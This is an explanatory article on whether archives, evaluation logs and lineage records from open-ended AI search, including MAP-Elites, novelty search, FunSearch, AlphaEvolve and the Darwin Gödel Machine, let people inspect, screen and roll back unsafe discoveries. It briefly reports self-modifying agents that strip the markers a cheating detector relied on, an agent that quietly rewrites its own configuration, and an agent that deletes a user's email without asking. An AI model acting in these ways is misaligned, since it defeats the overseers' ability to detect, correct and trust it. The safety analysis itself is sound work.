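# Can Quality-Diversity Archives and Novelty-Search Logs Help Contain Unsafe Discoveries in Open-Ended AI Search?

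## Open-ended search and the case for inspecting its archives

Open-ended search is automated search that keeps generating new designs, programs or behaviours instead of stopping at the best answer to one problem. It comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers, and is modelled on biological evolution, which has produced new forms of life for billions of years without a final goal. Many open-ended systems store what they find, because an odd result that is useless today may be a good starting point later. Since 2025, some developers of AI agents that rewrite their own code have argued that this store also makes the agents safer, because people can read it, find a harmful change and restore a version from before it. Critics doubt that anyone can trace much in a system designed to produce surprising results.

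An experiment with a walking robot illustrates most of the terms used here. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after it was damaged, so they first had a computer search for many different gaits in simulation. Each gait is a candidate, meaning one design produced by the search, and consists of 36 numbers that set how the joints swing. An evaluation is a single run of a candidate to measure it. Fitness, the score for how well a candidate performs, was walking speed. The behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises how a candidate behaves, was the share of time each of the six feet spent on the ground.

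The behaviour space is the set of all possible descriptor values. Cully and colleagues allowed five values per leg, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25, which divides the space into 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. In each cell the search kept only the fastest gait found so far, called the cell's elite. After millions of simulated gaits, the search had about 13,000 in its archive, which is the set of candidates or behaviours that an algorithm stores and uses to steer later search. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for many good candidates that behave differently from one another. Novelty search, a closely related method, ignores fitness and selects candidates that behave unlike earlier ones. In both, new candidates usually start as altered copies of old ones, so each has a lineage, the chain of parents and changes that led to it.

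*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected results, describes a search over the ways a six-footed robot could walk. The search filled a cell of the behaviour space that had looked impossible to fill, the one for walking with all six feet off the ground the whole time. When the puzzled team played the video, they saw the robot on its back, walking on its elbows. They could tell from the archive entry that the search had found something odd, but somebody had to watch the candidate run to find out what it was.

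Language models have widened what a search like this can produce. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a single coding agent, meaning a language model together with the code that gives it tools and instructions, and had it rewrite that code. Rewritten agents that still worked joined an archive and could become parents themselves. Each candidate is a whole agent, its fitness is the share of programming problems it solves, and its lineage is the chain of code edits back to the original agent. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a program search with two stores. One is a MAP-Elites grid with cells for features such as program complexity. The other holds every program the agents submit, including failures, with its source code, result and description. This second kind of record, which includes even the candidates the search rejects or replaces, is an evaluation log.

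### Novelty and learnability

The most widely cited attempt at an exact definition of open-endedness in the recent safety debate comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues. In this definition, an observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts (search candidates) and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable. The sequence is novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, a harder-to-predict artifact always appears later. It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence helps the observer predict a given later artifact.

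In symbols, let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, the size of the error, when someone who has seen the artifacts up to time t predicts the artifact at time T. Let E stand for the average over whatever is random in the system. Novelty is then the condition

∀ t, ∀ T > t, ∃ T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

and learnability the condition

∀ T, ∀ t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose a reviewer reads the first 100 candidates, then predicts candidate 200 with an average error of 2 and candidate 1,000 with an average error of 5. That increase in error is novelty. If a colleague who has read the first 900 candidates predicts candidate 1,000 with an average error of 3, the drop from 5 to 3 is learnability. A system needs both to be open-ended. Random static on a television is learnable, but it shows nothing new once a viewer knows its statistics. If the television keeps jumping between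 unrelated channels, each jump is new, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

Novelty makes a search harder to review, because someone who approves it based on its first hundred candidates has seen a sample that later candidates resemble less and less. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) build much of their case on this in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that safety is a property of the whole future sequence and changes over time, so a finding of acceptable risk at one stage does not carry over to the next. The argument is sound for a reviewer who approves the search once and stops reading. It is weaker for one who keeps reading, because the novelty condition holds the observer's knowledge fixed at time t, while this reviewer keeps learning.

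If a longer history makes the next candidate easier to predict, storing and studying that history should help. Hughes and colleagues give an example in POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that learn to cross them. Each change to a course is small, so the course's lineage is a good guide to its current form.

The help may be slight, though. Learnability only requires the observer's error to fall, and a fall from 5 to 4.99 is enough. The observer also chooses which errors count, so a reviewer who has become very good at predicting walking speeds may have learned nothing about which gaits would break the robot. Hughes and colleagues also describe a person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles and eventually starts to forget the early ones. A reader who no longer knows what a derivative is gets little from an article on the chain rule. People reviewing an archive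 also forget earlier entries that they may need to understand later ones, even though the archive still stores them.

No existing system keeps producing novelty indefinitely. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of possible tasks in a simulated world, showed little new behaviour after about a month, and Hughes and colleagues call such systems finitely open-ended. Sheth and colleagues place today's self-modifying agents on a continuum between static models and systems that meet the full definition of open-endedness. The formal result is therefore best read as a warning about how the review problem changes as these systems improve.

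### Incentives instead of products

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that designers can't simply tell an open-ended search to produce only safe things, because they don't directly control what it produces. They distinguish three things that are closely aligned in ordinary engineering. The ideal objective is what the experimenter has in mind, including safety. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. The agent incentives are whatever the resulting agents, if they can learn, come to pursue for themselves.

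In a directed search, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. Even a close match can allow objective hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. Ecoffet and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, and so might puncture its own bag to collect the same dirt repeatedly. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often a guess about which creative forces will eventually produce something good, rather than an attempt to match the ideal objective. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and it produced human intelligence. It also gave humans appetites that helped their ancestors reproduce but now, with food plentiful, cause obesity.

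Ecoffet and colleagues therefore compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy. They describe a tension between creativity and control, since rules loose enough to allow the discoveries that make the search worth running also let harmful ones through. Their evidence on how much control is possible is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape a population that is already evolving. But the cane toads that Australians released to control a pest badly damaged local ecologies and had no effect on the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that they offer few confident recommendations.

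Sheth and colleagues go further and describe a trilemma of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two worsens the third. They support it with examples from fast-growing agent software, but it remains a conjecture. It fits the problem of review fairly well, since the most obvious way to let reviewers keep up is to slow the search.

This makes inspection attractive, because a designer who cannot specify the products in advance can still examine them in the archive. However, an archive can store an agent's code and score without recording what the agent would pursue in new surroundings. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a workable system would have to bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to people's attention, which an archive does not do on its own.

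### The audit claim and its denial

In its strongest form, the proposal is that a search that rewrites programs should save every version, with its parent, the edit that produced it and its test results. Such a search would normally be alarming because each change replaces what was there before. *The Log is the Agent* (2026), which proposes building agents around a permanent event log, describes self-modification in conventional designs as invisible and irreversible. With a saved history, a reviewer who finds a bad agent can trace its lineage back to the edit that introduced the fault, discard every version descended from that edit and restart from a healthy ancestor. Rollback means returning the search to a state without the unsafe candidate and its effects. It suits an open-ended search better than a system that only improves its latest version, because an open-ended search already keeps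 old versions.

Zhang and colleagues make this claim for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their ethics statement describes "a complete, auditable lineage (archive) of code changes and evaluations" that enables rollback and later analysis. Sakana AI, a company that partnered in the work, reports that some agents, when set to reduce their own faking of tool use, removed the markers that the researchers' detector relied on. The company credits the lineage with letting people catch this quickly. Ganesan (2026) makes the same claim in *Infinity Machine* for a self-improving research agent in which "every self-modification is auditable and reversible".

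The evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. Sakana AI's case is real and relevant, but it covers only cheating that people caught, and nobody can count the hacks they missed. The company writes that preventing such cheating needs more work. Ganesan reports one gated attempt by the system to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, but the gate rejected it on cost, so there was little to reverse. *The Log is the Agent* leaves building a self-improving system to future work.

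Sheth and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that open-ended AI reduces traceability. Small differences early in a run cascade, so a second run ends up in a different state. Reproducing a given state would require the intermediate feedback from the environment and the system's internal states, which are hard to recreate. It is also harder to identify what caused an outcome. The usual method is to change one thing and compare the results, but in an open-ended run the change affects everything that follows, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

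Much of this disagreement comes from the word "trace". The developers use it to mean that a person can read the chain of edits behind an agent, while Sheth and colleagues use it to mean that a person can reproduce an outcome and say what caused it. Both can be right about the same run. A reviewer might have all 30 edits in an agent's lineage and still not know that the bad behaviour requires both the 4th and the 19th, plus a chance reply from the language model during testing. The critics offer no experiment in which reviewers with a full lineage failed to find a fault, so it is unclear how often this happens. They don't reject records, and their own remedies include reasoning traces that people can audit and human filtering of what the search may build on.

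The developers have meanwhile moved towards the critics' position. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine and shares two of its authors. The researchers log and publish every prompt, tool call, code change and failure. They also warn that such systems may evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", that transparency alone is not enough, and that safety will increasingly depend on how faithful the evaluation signals are. For now, their runs level off within a few hundred iterations.

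### Four tests

A discovery is inspectable if people can read what it is and how it came about. It is contained if it can neither cause harm outside the search nor shape what the search produces next. A discovery can easily have one property without the other. A program that nobody understands is contained if it never leaves a sealed computer and somebody then deletes it. Sheth and colleagues cite an agent that began deleting a user's email after it had lost the instruction to ask first, and that the user could not stop remotely. A perfect log would have made those deletions inspectable without stopping them. Searches can now also run on physical machines. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) reports quality-diversity learning directly on a four-legged robot, where a bad candidate can make the robot fall before anyone has read the candidate's entry.

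An archive can work against containment because the search builds new candidates from its entries. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every archived agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so an unsafe agent that goes unnoticed may produce descendants. Containment therefore requires screening, which means deciding whether a candidate is safe enough to run, keep, use as a parent or release. Archives and logs must pass four tests to help with that decision and with repairing the damage when it is wrong. If they fail any one of them, containment depends on other means, such as the sandbox.

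1. Is the record complete? The robot's archive kept about 13,000 gaits out of millions, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive leaves out agents that can no longer edit code.

2. Does the record show the unsafe property? In one of Ganesan's autonomous runs a score that an agent had written pointed the wrong way, and none of the checks caught it. Stored scores from such a run mislead anyone who takes them at face value.

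3. Can people review it in time? Sheth and colleagues relay a report of an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Anyone could have opened the file, and it took two weeks for someone to notice the change in behaviour.

4. Can people undo the discovery? Deleting an entry is easy. By then the candidate may have descendants, other agents may have copied its tricks, and its effects may have left the computer.

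## What archives and logs record, and what they throw away

A search algorithm stores what it needs to find its next candidate, which is usually less than a reviewer needs. Whether the record is complete depends on the algorithm's rules for adding and deleting entries. These rules and the gaps they leave vary considerably between algorithms.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the standard version of the algorithm. The user picks a fitness measure and a few behavioural features, and divides the range of each feature into bins to make the cells. The computer generates a batch of random candidates, evaluates them and puts the fittest one for each cell into the grid. It then repeats five steps until the time or computing budget runs out:

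1. Pick a filled cell at random and take its elite as the parent.
2. Copy the parent with random changes, or mix it with another elite.
3. Run the new candidate and measure its fitness and behaviour.
4. Use the behaviour to find the candidate's cell.
5. Store the newcomer if the cell is empty or if the newcomer is fitter than the occupant. Otherwise drop it.

When a newcomer wins, the algorithm deletes the old occupant. When it loses, the algorithm never stores it. In the published pseudocode the entire memory consists of two tables, X for the candidate in each cell and P for its fitness. If the new candidate x′ has descriptor b′ and fitness p′, the update is

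if P(b′) = ∅ or P(b′) < p′, then P(b′) ← p′ and X(b′) ← x′

which overwrites whatever was there. Neither table has room for the parent, the time of entry or the number of candidates that the cell has turned away. Anyone who wants a lineage has to add it.

Suppose a search looks for controllers for a simulated delivery robot that can raise and lower its body. Fitness is the number of parcels the robot delivers per hour. The behaviour descriptor is its mean speed and body height, each divided into 20 bins, which gives 400 cells. The archive keeps one controller per cell, so after 1,000,000 evaluations it holds at most 400 controllers, or 0.04 per cent of those evaluated.

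Suppose evaluation 412,000 produces a controller in the cell for speed bin 14 and height bin 6. It delivers 11.8 parcels an hour, the best so far in that cell, but it doesn't brake for people who step in front of it. The fitness measure ignores braking, so the algorithm stores the controller in the archive. At evaluation 412,900, another controller in the same cell brakes properly and delivers 11.9 parcels an hour, so the algorithm overwrites the dangerous one. A reviewer who opens the final archive finds a safe controller in that cell and can't tell that a dangerous one was ever there.

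The dangerous controller could produce offspring in the meantime. If all 400 cells are full, it has a 1 in 400 chance of being chosen as the parent at each step, so over 900 steps it has 2.25 offspring on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (399/400)⁹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Some of these offspring may have inherited the fault and been stored in other cells, and the archive does not show where they came from.

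Deletion helps because a deleted controller can't become a parent again. But the outcome depended only on fitness, not on danger. If the dangerous controller had reached 12.0 parcels an hour, it would have stayed in the archive, and there would be no record of the safe newcomer.

Saving regular copies of the grid helps only a little. A copy every 10,000 evaluations gives 100 copies containing at most 40,000 entries in total, or 4 per cent of the run. A controller that holds its cell for 900 evaluations has about a 9 per cent chance of appearing in a copy. The controller in the example held its cell only between the copies at 410,000 and 420,000, so neither includes it.

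The grid is a complete record of two things, though. A filled cell never becomes empty again, so an empty cell means that no candidate in the whole search landed there. And the fitness in a cell is the highest that any candidate in that cell achieved. If the robot is unsafe above a certain average speed whatever else it does, a reviewer who finds the cells above that speed empty knows that none of the million runs averaged more than that. Some controller might still exceed it, since, as Mouret and Clune point out, a cell may be empty because the behaviour is impossible or because the search failed to find it. Versions that wipe most of the grid from time to time don't keep a complete record of either.

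Some newer versions also keep data from rejected candidates. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (Faldor, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that saves each step of a new candidate's run before deciding whether to admit the candidate. Each saved step contains the robot's state, its action, the reward, the next state and the behaviour descriptor for the whole run. For the delivery robot, that could include the moment when somebody stepped out and the robot drove on. The system uses these steps to train a neural network that estimates which actions lead to high reward. It doesn't save the rejected controller with them, so a reviewer might see that a controller failed to brake but be unable to run it again.

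### Novelty search

Novelty search has no contest over fitness. It gives each candidate a novelty score, which is the mean distance between its behaviour and the k nearest behaviours that the search can compare it with:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, ξ₁) + … + dist(x, ξₖ)]

Here x is the candidate's behaviour descriptor, and ξ₁ to ξₖ are its nearest neighbours in the current population and the archive. The distance is usually Euclidean. Candidates with high scores survive and become parents. The archive lets the search compare new behaviours with ones that have left the population.

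For the delivery robot, suppose k is 3 and distance is in bins. A controller at speed 14 and height 6, with neighbours at (13, 6), (14, 7) and (15, 7), has distances of 1, 1 and 1.41, so its novelty is 1.14. A controller at (19, 2) whose nearest neighbours are 3, 4 and 5 bins away has a novelty of 4.

Most versions admit only some candidates to the archive, and there are several ways to choose them. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) describes the original method, which admits a candidate if its novelty score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 2, the controller at (19, 2) gets in and the one at (14, 6) does not. The controller that fails to brake would also stay out, because its speed and height are ordinary.

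The threshold may also change during the run. In *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers*, Dale, Miller and colleagues (2018) used novelty search to measure how many different behaviours a computing material, such as a film of carbon nanotubes, can produce. Their threshold starts at 3. It rises by 20 per cent if more than 10 behaviours enter the archive during an interval, and falls by 5 per cent if none does. A behaviour that scores 3.2 would enter at the start of the run, but not after one rise, to 3.6.

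Other versions add a fixed number of members from each generation to the archive, as Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021) do with controllers in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space*. The members added can be the most novel in the generation or chosen at random.

A novelty threshold favours unusual behaviours and hides from a reviewer how common each one was, whereas random sampling shows roughly how common behaviours were but often misses rare ones. If the archive takes a random 1 per cent of the million controllers and never deletes any, it has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a fault that 300 controllers share, but only a 1 per cent chance of including a fault that one controller has.

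Even a behaviour admitted to the archive may be hard to follow up. The search needs only the descriptor to compute novelty, and Dale and colleagues archived only the behaviour, without the settings that produced it. A reviewer would see that something unusual happened at (19, 2) but would not have the settings needed to run it again.

Order of arrival can matter too. Cully and Demiris describe an early hybrid of novelty search and quality-diversity search that kept the first candidate it found of each type and rejected later ones, even if they were better. MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate of each type, so the two methods could produce archives with few controllers in common from the same million runs. A later hybrid replaced entries with better ones of a similar type, but the replacements were often less unusual, which eroded the edges of the collection. For the delivery robot, those edges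 contain the controllers with extreme speeds and heights.

Some versions of novelty search keep no archive, and most of these compare candidates only with the current population. *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) instead uses two neural networks, each of which turns a behaviour descriptor into a list of numbers. The first network has fixed random weights, and the search trains the second to copy the first one's output on every behaviour it encounters. The novelty score is the size of the difference between the two outputs, which is small for familiar behaviours and larger for new ones.

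A novelty search can work well enough and still leave almost nothing to audit. BR-NS, for example, empties its training data after every generation and returns the trained network and any candidates that solved the task. Someone could later feed a behaviour to its two networks to estimate roughly whether the search had visited it, but nobody could list the visited behaviours or recover a controller that failed the task.

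Researchers also disagree about what the archive does for the search. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* that a large archive makes the search return to behaviours it has already seen, and that this is often useful. Reaching a new area may require a rare mutation of an old candidate, so the search has to revisit the old area often enough for that mutation to occur. They call the usual explanation, that the archive prevents such returns, inaccurate or at least incomplete, although they had relied on it a year earlier.

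The experiments use a toy problem in which every possible behaviour lies on a spiral. Measuring novelty by straight-line distance makes points on the outer turns look more novel than they are, and the mutations also push outwards. Without an archive, the search got stuck near the outer edge. With an unlimited archive, the outer turns filled up until candidates there stopped looking novel, and the population moved back towards the centre. It kept moving out and in, by less each time, until it had covered the whole spiral. Archives of 50, 100 or 200 entries were too small to cause a full return, and the search needed more than 1,000 entries to succeed reliably.

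This is a two-dimensional toy problem, and Salehi and colleagues note that higher-dimensional spaces offer many more paths between two points. They don't show that the usual explanation is wrong in larger problems. On either explanation, though, the archive's purpose is to guide the search, and it can do this well while leaving out most of what happened. In the spiral experiments, additions to the ordinary archive and removals from it were both random. Salehi and colleagues also mention evidence in *BR-NS* that a novelty archive in a limited behaviour space tends towards an even spread. This is good for exploration, but if 90 per cent of the delivery robot's controllers drove at top speed, an evenly spread archive would not show it.

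### Program databases

When a language model writes the candidates, the archive is usually called a program database. One of the first well-known systems of this kind was FunSearch, which looks for short programs that solve open mathematical problems (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). FunSearch takes two programs from the database, shows them to the model with the better one last, and asks for an improved version. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it. The database consists of islands, which are groups of programs that evolve separately.

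FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or gives an invalid output. Every four hours, it also deletes all the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with a copy of the best program from a surviving one. These rules make sense for finding good mathematics, but they remove some of the most interesting cases for a safety review. A program that tried to use far more memory than allowed, for example, would count as incorrect and be discarded. The rules can also cut a lineage short, because a program that moves to a new island leaves its ancestors behind, and a later reset may delete them.

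The programs FunSearch keeps are unusually readable. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one of these programs treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and improved a bound that had changed little in 20 years. This is good evidence that people can learn things from a program database that the scores don't show. However, this case was favourable because the program was short and the researchers were studying one of the best results, instead of looking through a million programs for a fault.

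AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, evolves files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. Published accounts differ on which of the sampled programs it stores. The pseudocode in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) ends its loop by adding every new program to the database with its results, but the caption beneath it mentions only promising solutions. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database.

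AlphaEvolve can also test candidates in stages and stop testing those that do badly on the early, easy cases. This saves computing time, but even a record that includes the weak candidates will contain fewer measurements of them.

The commercial version has clearer documentation. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, as it stood in late 2026, says the service logs the metrics and "full source code of every generated mutation", and that customers can query these records. Each program links to its parents, and one experiment can include up to 100,000 programs. This is close to a full evaluation log, and it shows that a large operator can offer one as a standard feature.

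The log still has gaps. The reference lists fields for a program's files, a short description of the change, and the evaluator's scores and remarks, but not for the prompt given to the language model. The customer runs the programs and sends back the results, so if a program tried to open a network connection during its test, the log would contain the code but would record the attempt only if the customer's evaluator detected and reported it.

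OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, uses a MAP-Elites grid on each island. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes using it to find rules for freeing up a language model's working memory. In a run of 1,500 iterations, about 12 per cent of the model's outputs, or roughly 180 programs, passed the tests and entered the archive. That share is far higher than the delivery robot's 0.04 per cent, mainly because the run was much shorter. A reviewer with only the archive would still miss about seven in eight outputs.

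Rejected programs can be missing from research data too. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs from four systems, with 10,672 different programs. The dataset marks 1,708 of them as rejected, all from GEPA, which rejected 80 per cent of its programs. ShinkaEvolve, another of the four, is known for rejecting candidates that are too similar to earlier ones, but none of its programs in the dataset are marked as rejected. Its 18 runs made 4,442 calls to language models and left 1,872 programs. Some of the extra calls may have had other purposes, such as judging novelty, but the most likely reason for the missing rejections is that ShinkaEvolve discards similar candidates before recording them. A reviewer would easily mistake it for a system that never rejects anything.

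In most program searches, the model writes each candidate in one go and the evaluator then runs it, so a list of candidates is also a list of everything that ran. In *AgenticEvolve*, one of the newest systems, an agent develops each candidate by running its own experiments between formal evaluations. The log of submitted programs doesn't by itself cover the code the agent ran in those experiments, which can also do harm.

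### Four kinds of record

Besides elite archives, novelty archives and evaluation logs, many program searches keep a lineage tree. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the common form, in which each node stores a program's source code, its scores, the edit that produced it and the model's stated reasoning. Each program links to its parent, or to several parents if the model combined them.

A lineage tree can miss programs that influenced a new one. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain a parent program to modify and other programs as inspiration. OpenEvolve adds three to five of these inspiration programs. If the model copies a dangerous trick from one of them, the recorded parent won't contain the trick, and tracing the parents back won't lead to its source. Only a record of the full prompt would show the connection. Pelleriti and colleagues save prompts separately from parent links, so a reviewer could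 check their data for this.

Trees also differ in whether they keep dead branches. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program was a median of 6 steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and 4 on programming contests, while a typical run produced about 100 programs. A tree that kept only the best program and its ancestors would leave out well over 90 per cent of the programs in a typical run.

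The table applies the four kinds of record to the delivery robot. The last column concerns the controller that didn't brake and lost its cell after 900 evaluations.

| Record | What it preserves | What it leaves out | Entries after 1,000,000 evaluations | Would it include the lost controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite archive | The fittest candidate in each cell and its fitness | Every beaten candidate and, by default, all parents | At most 400 | No |
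| Novelty archive | Behaviours that pass a threshold or fill a quota, sometimes without the candidate | Most ordinary behaviours, or most behaviours of any kind if admission is random | Depends on the rule; a limit of 3,000 would be 0.3 per cent | Only by luck, since its speed and height were ordinary |
| Lineage tree | Candidates, their parents and often the edits between them | Influences other than parents and, in some versions, dead branches | Up to 1,000,000 | Yes if the tree keeps dead branches; otherwise only if a descendant survives |
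| Evaluation log | Every candidate that ran, with its scores and any other saved output | Whatever nobody measured or saved | 1,000,000 | Yes, but the missing brake shows only if the log includes the robot's movements |

In practice these records overlap. The Google Cloud service combines an evaluation log with parent links. A good log should include parents, because a million unconnected entries would help little in finding where a fault began.

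### The cost of a full log

Disk space rarely limits what a log can keep. If the delivery robot's controller consists of 36 numbers, as each of the six-legged robot's gaits does, a log entry could hold those numbers plus the speed, height, fitness, parent, random seed and time. At 8 bytes each, these 42 numbers take up 336 bytes, so a million entries need 336 megabytes. If each controller is instead a small neural network with 10,000 weights of 4 bytes each, a million entries need about 40 gigabytes.

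Recording what the robot did takes more storage. Thirty sensor readings, taken 50 times a second for a minute at 4 bytes each, add 360 kilobytes per run. A million runs would take 360 gigabytes, which still fits on one ordinary disk. Video of every run would take far more.

Program searches produce relatively few candidates, so their logs are fairly small. A typical run in the data from Pelleriti and colleagues used about 1.7 million tokens (fragments of words) of prompts and 0.5 million tokens of model output. At roughly 4 bytes per token, that is 9 megabytes for about 100 programs. An experiment with 100,000 programs, the most that Google Cloud allows, would need about 9 gigabytes at the same rate. Storing that text would cost far less than running the language model. Test outputs and copies of the software environment would need additional space.

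Archives stay small because a novelty search has to compare new candidates with the archive in every generation. Salehi and colleagues say this work grows as M log M, where M is the number of stored behaviours, so going from 3,000 behaviours to a million would multiply it by about 575. They add that memory is rarely an issue on modern hardware. A log doesn't add to the comparison work because the search never has to read it.

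Dale and colleagues kept the archive and the log separate. Their archive "does not provide a complete picture of all the behaviours explored", so they also saved every behaviour, with the settings that produced it, in a database that has no influence on the search. They did this to measure how much of the behaviour space each material could cover, not for safety. But their system shows that a full log needs no change to the search algorithm, although someone has to decide to build it.

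That decision has to come before the run. If a team forgets to log a search on a simulated robot, it can sometimes recover the data by rerunning the search from the same random seed, provided the simulator gives the same result every time. A search that uses a language model can't be recovered this way. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 points at which a search had found a new best program, and gave a language model the exact saved prompt from each one 10 times. The new programs nearly always ran, and their median score was 76 per cent of the original's, but the median share of exact copies was zero. A team that saved the prompts and discarded the programs would therefore keep a rough idea of what the search could do, but lose the particular program that a reviewer might need to examine.

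The team saved the source code, test outputs, parent links, prompts, run settings and what they needed to rerun the programs. They left out any run they couldn't replay. Different systems log different parts of a search, so they also had to convert everything to a common format. These records let them find things that an archive of winners would not have shown. For example, about 30 per cent of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. Detecting those copies requires the old versions, including ones the search had stopped building on.

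A full log is itself a safety risk because it keeps a runnable copy of every dangerous candidate that MAP-Elites would have deleted. Its owner has to restrict who can open it and make sure the search can't draw parents from it.

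## Whether behaviour descriptors reveal unsafe behaviour

A full log of the delivery robot's search has a million entries, too many for reviewers to watch every controller drive. They will start with the numbers beside each entry, mainly the fitness and the behaviour descriptor. Descriptors often don't distinguish dangerous controllers from harmless ones, because a descriptor leaves out most of what a candidate does.

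### Many candidates, one descriptor

*Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) describes a descriptor as a projection of a candidate's effects onto a few dimensions. Different candidates can therefore have the same descriptor. For example, Mouret and Clune point out that many robot blueprints, perhaps infinitely many, share the same height, weight and energy use.

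Suppose two of the delivery robot's controllers are in the cell for speed bin 14 and height bin 6. When a person steps in front of the robot, one controller makes it step around the person and the other makes it shove past. The robot's mean speed and body height are about the same in both cases, so the descriptor doesn't distinguish the two controllers.

Screening by cell means giving one verdict to every candidate in a cell. Let c(x) be the cell of candidate x, and let s(x) be 1 if x is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Screening by cell can be free of mistakes only if

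c(x) = c(y) ⇒ s(x) = s(y) for all candidates x and y,

or in words, if safety is constant within each cell. In practice it would be enough for safety to be nearly constant. If a share q of the candidates in a cell is unsafe, approving the cell is wrong for q of them and blocking it is wrong for 1 − q. The better verdict is therefore still wrong for the smaller of the two shares.

If the million controllers are spread evenly over the 400 cells, each cell receives 2,500. Suppose 5 per cent of these shove people. Approving the cell lets through 125 dangerous controllers, and blocking it rejects 2,375 harmless ones. No reviewer can separate the two groups by looking at the cell alone. Smaller cells help only if shoving varies with speed or height, and the two controllers above would still share a smaller cell.

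The condition does hold for some hazards. If a warehouse floor gives way under robots above a certain weight limit, and weight is one of the grid's dimensions, then every cell is wholly safe or wholly unsafe except those whose weight range includes that limit.

MAP-Elites also keeps only the fittest controller in each cell, which may not be typical of the controllers tried there. At the same speed, a controller that shoves people takes a shorter route than one that steps round them, so it delivers more parcels. Suppose the number of parcels per hour follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the shovers average 1 parcel more. The fittest of the 2,500 controllers is then a shover about 57 per cent of the time, although only 5 per cent of the controllers shove. Wherever a dangerous shortcut raises fitness, the archive will contain a higher proportion of dangerous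 controllers than the search as a whole.

Even a complete record of a candidate's behaviour in the tests would not show whether it is safe elsewhere. Salehi and colleagues note that candidates with very different settings can behave almost identically. Two such controllers might act differently in a building the search never simulated.

### Hand-designed measures

Most quality-diversity searches use measures that a person has chosen. Each measure has a name and usually a unit, which is a great help to a reviewer. For example, a reviewer could see at a glance that the six-legged robot's entry for no foot contact was odd.

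Designers choose these measures to get a useful variety of candidates, usually without danger in mind, so the measures can miss unsafe behaviour. Paolo and colleagues say that choosing them takes prior knowledge of the system and the task. A designer who wants delivery robots for different buildings will sensibly choose speed and height. Program searches often use features such as the complexity of the code. A program that sorts a customer list and one that also sends the list to a stranger may differ by a single line, so they would probably share a cell.

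Two older cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* show that a sensible measure can reveal little about the behaviour that produced a score. In the first, the researcher Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. Krcah initially defined fitness as the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before.

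Krcah found out why only by watching the creatures. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the somersault swung the foot high into the air, which earned the score without a jump. The stored numbers contained a hint, since a tenfold improvement in a very tall creature is odd, but they were equally consistent with a creature that jumped extremely well.

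The second case involved a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, that had to reach a target point in midair. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long to succeed. The researchers watched the arm and saw that its main motor was disabled. The arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target, then whipped it back so that inertia turned the whole robot, and repeated this until it reached the target.

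A descriptor based on the arm's final position would have shown nothing wrong, because the arm did reach the target. In a workshop, the whipping elbow could hit somebody. These searches were small enough for researchers to watch the odd results, and in both cases they looked because they had noticed something in the numbers. They would have no such reason to look for a fault that left the scores and running time normal.

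### Measures learned by compression

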